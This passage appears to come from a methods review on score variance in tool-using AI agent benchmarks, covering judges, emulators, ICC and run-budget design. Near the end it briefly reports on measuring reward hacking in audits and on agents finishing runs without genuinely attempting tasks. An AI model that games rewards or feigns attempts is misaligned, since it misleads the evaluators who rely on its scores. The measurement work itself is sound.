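Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated both whole runs and judging in *MM-ToolSandBox*. Their benchmark has 258 scenarios in which agents use tools in response to images. The tools are ordinary code, and GPT-5.4 plays the user.

| Agent | Standard deviation, three complete runs | Standard deviation, same trajectories judged three times |
|---|---|---|
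| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Each complete run includes a new judgment, so the true variance between runs cannot be smaller than the variance from the judge alone. For Kimi K2.6, the measured variance between runs is smaller, which shows how unreliable estimates from three repeats are. The 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. For GPT-5.4, the judge would account for about 60% of the variance between runs, but this figure is just as rough.

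Changing the judge had a much larger effect than rerunning the same judge. When Ma and colleagues scored the same trajectories from ten agents with three different judges, the average success rate was 31.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35.3% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 39.3% with Qwen3.5-397B. An analysis like the one for StableToolBench gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points between judges and a residual of 2.0 points.

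Here the residual can be divided further. It contains no agent sampling because the trajectories were fixed. The judge's noise, estimated from the repeated judgments, is about 0.9 points. The rest is an interaction between agent and judge with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Part of this interaction comes from the Qwen judge, which gave especially high scores to Qwen agents.

Emulators might show a similar pattern, with small variation between runs of the same emulator and large shifts between different emulators. The interaction would be harder to measure, though, because each emulator produces a different trajectory, while several judges can score the same finished one.

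### What larger variance studies leave out

*EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents by Bogavelli and colleagues, divides the variance in the scores of individual conversations among scenario, trial and judge. On the measures that a judge scored, the trial accounted for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance and the judge for 5.5% to 37.5%, depending on the system and the measure. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the trial component to random behaviour by the agent. But each trial also reruns the simulated caller, so some of that variance may come from the caller. The benchmark's tools are deterministic, so they add no noise.

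A much larger study from October 2026 has no environment component at all. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, which are the software around the models. When they repeatedly refitted a version of their analysis with one part of the data left out, the average shares were:

| Source | Share of variance in single task results |
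|---|---|
| Differences between tasks in a benchmark | 33% |
| Differences between benchmarks | 26% |
| Residual | 24% |
| Interaction of task and scaffold | 5% |
| Model | 3% |
| Scaffold | 2% |
| Other interactions | 7% |

The 3% of variance that Hardy and colleagues attribute to the model is compatible with the 98% attributed to agents on StableToolBench. Hardy and colleagues analyzed variance in the results of single tasks, where difficulty dominates. The StableToolBench figure is for averages over the same several hundred tasks, so differences in difficulty do not affect it. The 24% residual in Hardy and colleagues' analysis could include some environment noise, but it cannot be split because few combinations of task, model and scaffold had repeated runs.

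Their reliability formula is still useful for emulators. Hardy and colleagues treat reliability as the share of variance in the scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With emulators in place of scaffolds, the formula becomes:

reliability = agent variance / (agent variance + V_task / tasks + V_emulator / emulators + residual / (tasks × emulators))

V_task is the variance of the agent's interaction with tasks, and V_emulator is the variance of its interaction with emulators. Adding tasks reduces the first and last error terms but not the emulator term, which falls only if the evaluator uses more emulators. Hardy and colleagues found the same limit with scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

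For StableToolBench, a single run per agent at one setting ranks the eight agents with a reliability of about 0.99, but the three similar agents with a reliability of about 0.59.

### Intraclass correlation

Evaluators who run each task several times often summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside accuracy:

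ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

Between-task variance measures how much average success rates differ across tasks, and within-task variance measures how much repeated runs of the same task differ. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means each task gives the same result on every run, and 0 means all tasks have the same success rate and all the variation comes from repeated runs. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the ICC with web search was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, based on 64 runs per question.

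The ICC cannot separate variance caused by the environment from variance caused by the agent, because the variance within tasks includes everything that changed between runs. Suppose a perfectly consistent agent fails 30% of its runs because an emulator randomly rejects payments, while another agent has flawless tools but forgets to pay in 30% of its runs. Both produce the same record of passes and failures, so they have the same ICC, even though a developer would need to fix the emulator in the first case and the agent in the second.

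A biased emulator can raise the ICC. Suppose an agent would solve every task 80% of the time with real tools, which gives an ICC of 0. If the emulator always breaks half of the tasks, the agent's success rate is 0 on those tasks and stays at 80% on the others. The variance between tasks rises to 0.16 and the average variance within tasks falls to 0.08, so the ICC rises to 0.67. On the scale that Mustahsan and colleagues use, reliability has gone from poor to moderate, although the emulator's faults have cut the score from 80% to 40%. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. With emulated tools, that rule is safe only when the emulator's bias is known.

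*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC differently, to find how well a single run distinguishes between agent configurations on a task. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average of *k* runs:

reliability of k runs = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.3, five runs give a reliability of 0.68, and reaching 0.8 takes about ten. The formula treats the errors in different runs as independent, so it does not account for shared errors, such as a wrong balance that every run reads from the same cache.

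The same paper warns that an agent can finish a run without genuinely attempting the task. It therefore analyses how often agents make a genuine attempt separately from how much scores vary among those attempts. This separation would also be useful for emulated tools, where an early false failure can end a run.

### Estimates by type of environment

The table combines the evidence on the environment's share. "Within an agent" refers to variation in one agent's score, excluding differences between agents.

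| Environment | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tools in code, no simulated user | No emulator noise, by design | Errors in the code can still bias scores |
| Real tools in isolated containers | Agent and environment together: standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks | Mostly agent sampling |
| Tools in code with a simulated user | Agent and user together: 40% to 80% of variance in single conversations on judge-scored measures | The user's part is smaller when it follows a short list of answers |
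| Cache and real services backed by an emulator | Emulator setting: 33% of variance within an agent (interval 3% to 90%) | Up to about 75% with emulator noise and interaction |
| Emulator writes every response | A change of emulator shifts scores, but no variance share | Probably a larger share than with a cache |
| One model writes the scenario, user messages and tool responses | Can outweigh the agent on some measures | Depends heavily on the behaviour tested |

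The 75% in the fourth row is based on the assumption that StableToolBench's agents vary as little as the steadiest agent on SWE-bench Verified. Adjusted for the number of tasks, that agent's variance would be about 0.36. The remaining 0.71 of the residual would then come from the environment, as would the 0.52 for the settings, for a total of 1.23 out of 1.59. If the agents vary more than this, the environment's share is closer to one third.

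The environment's share of score variance should be larger in the fifth row, because no stored responses keep the environment consistent between runs. A low temperature or short responses could offset this.

The last row is the most relevant to safety scores. In the experiment with two auditors and two targets in *Audit tools of the trade*, the auditor accounts for about 95% of the variation among the four average reward-hacking scores without extra material, and the target and the interaction account for less than 3% each. These percentages apply only to reward hacking. They also don't apply to ToolEmu or other tests in which the emulator writes only the tool responses, because Petri's auditor also invents the situation and plays the user. Two auditors are too few to estimate how much auditors vary in general.

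For a benchmark of several hundred tasks with a cache, a reasonable working estimate is that changing the emulator's version or temperature adds a standard deviation of about 0.7 points to scores. This is negligible when agents are ten points apart but important when they are two points apart. Switching to an emulator from a different model family could shift scores much more, and the StableToolBench figures do not give an upper bound for that shift.

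### A minimum design for repeats and reporting

An evaluator with a limited budget should divide the runs between at least two emulators from different companies. For two agents with the same tasks and emulators,

variance of the difference = 2 × (interaction variance / m + run variance / (m × r))

Suppose a quarter of StableToolBench's residual variance is interaction between agent and emulator, and the rest is run variance. With six runs per agent on one emulator, the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Three runs on each of two emulators take about the same resources and reduce it to 0.7. If emulators favoured particular agents as strongly as the judges did in *MM-ToolSandBox*, the standard deviations would be 2.6 and 1.9 points. Under this model, splitting the runs never increases the standard deviation, and it lets evaluators check whether the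 ranking depends on the emulator.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis to choose the number of runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level,

runs per agent ≈ 16 × run variance / difference²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs per agent. This calculation leaves out the interaction with the emulator, so nine is a minimum when the tools are emulated.

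Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks makes an estimate of average performance more precise than repeating the same ones. Their advice needs an exception for emulated tools, because without repeats the evaluator cannot measure the run variance. A workable minimum is:

1. Run every agent three times with each of two emulators, on all tasks and from the same original cache. Four agents would need 24 complete runs.
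2. Score a sample of finished trajectories three times with the same judge, and once with a judge from another company.
3. Pick 30 runs at random and one tool call from each. Generate five responses to each call and continue the agent four times from each response, which makes 600 partial runs.
4. Repeat some of the tasks with real tools where this is safe, to detect any bias that the emulators share.

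An evaluator with only two emulators should report the difference in scores between them rather than a variance component, because two values are too few to show how much emulators vary in general. If the budget doesn't cover running every agent with both, the second emulator is most useful for the agents whose scores are closest.

Evaluators should publish the score of every run for each pairing of agent and emulator, along with the results for individual tasks, so that others can calculate the variance components. They should also report the emulator's exact version, prompt and temperature, the dates of the runs, and the number of calls each agent made, including how many received recorded, real and emulated responses. They should label each error bar to show whether they repeated the judging, the agent's run with the same emulator, or the whole test with a different emulator.
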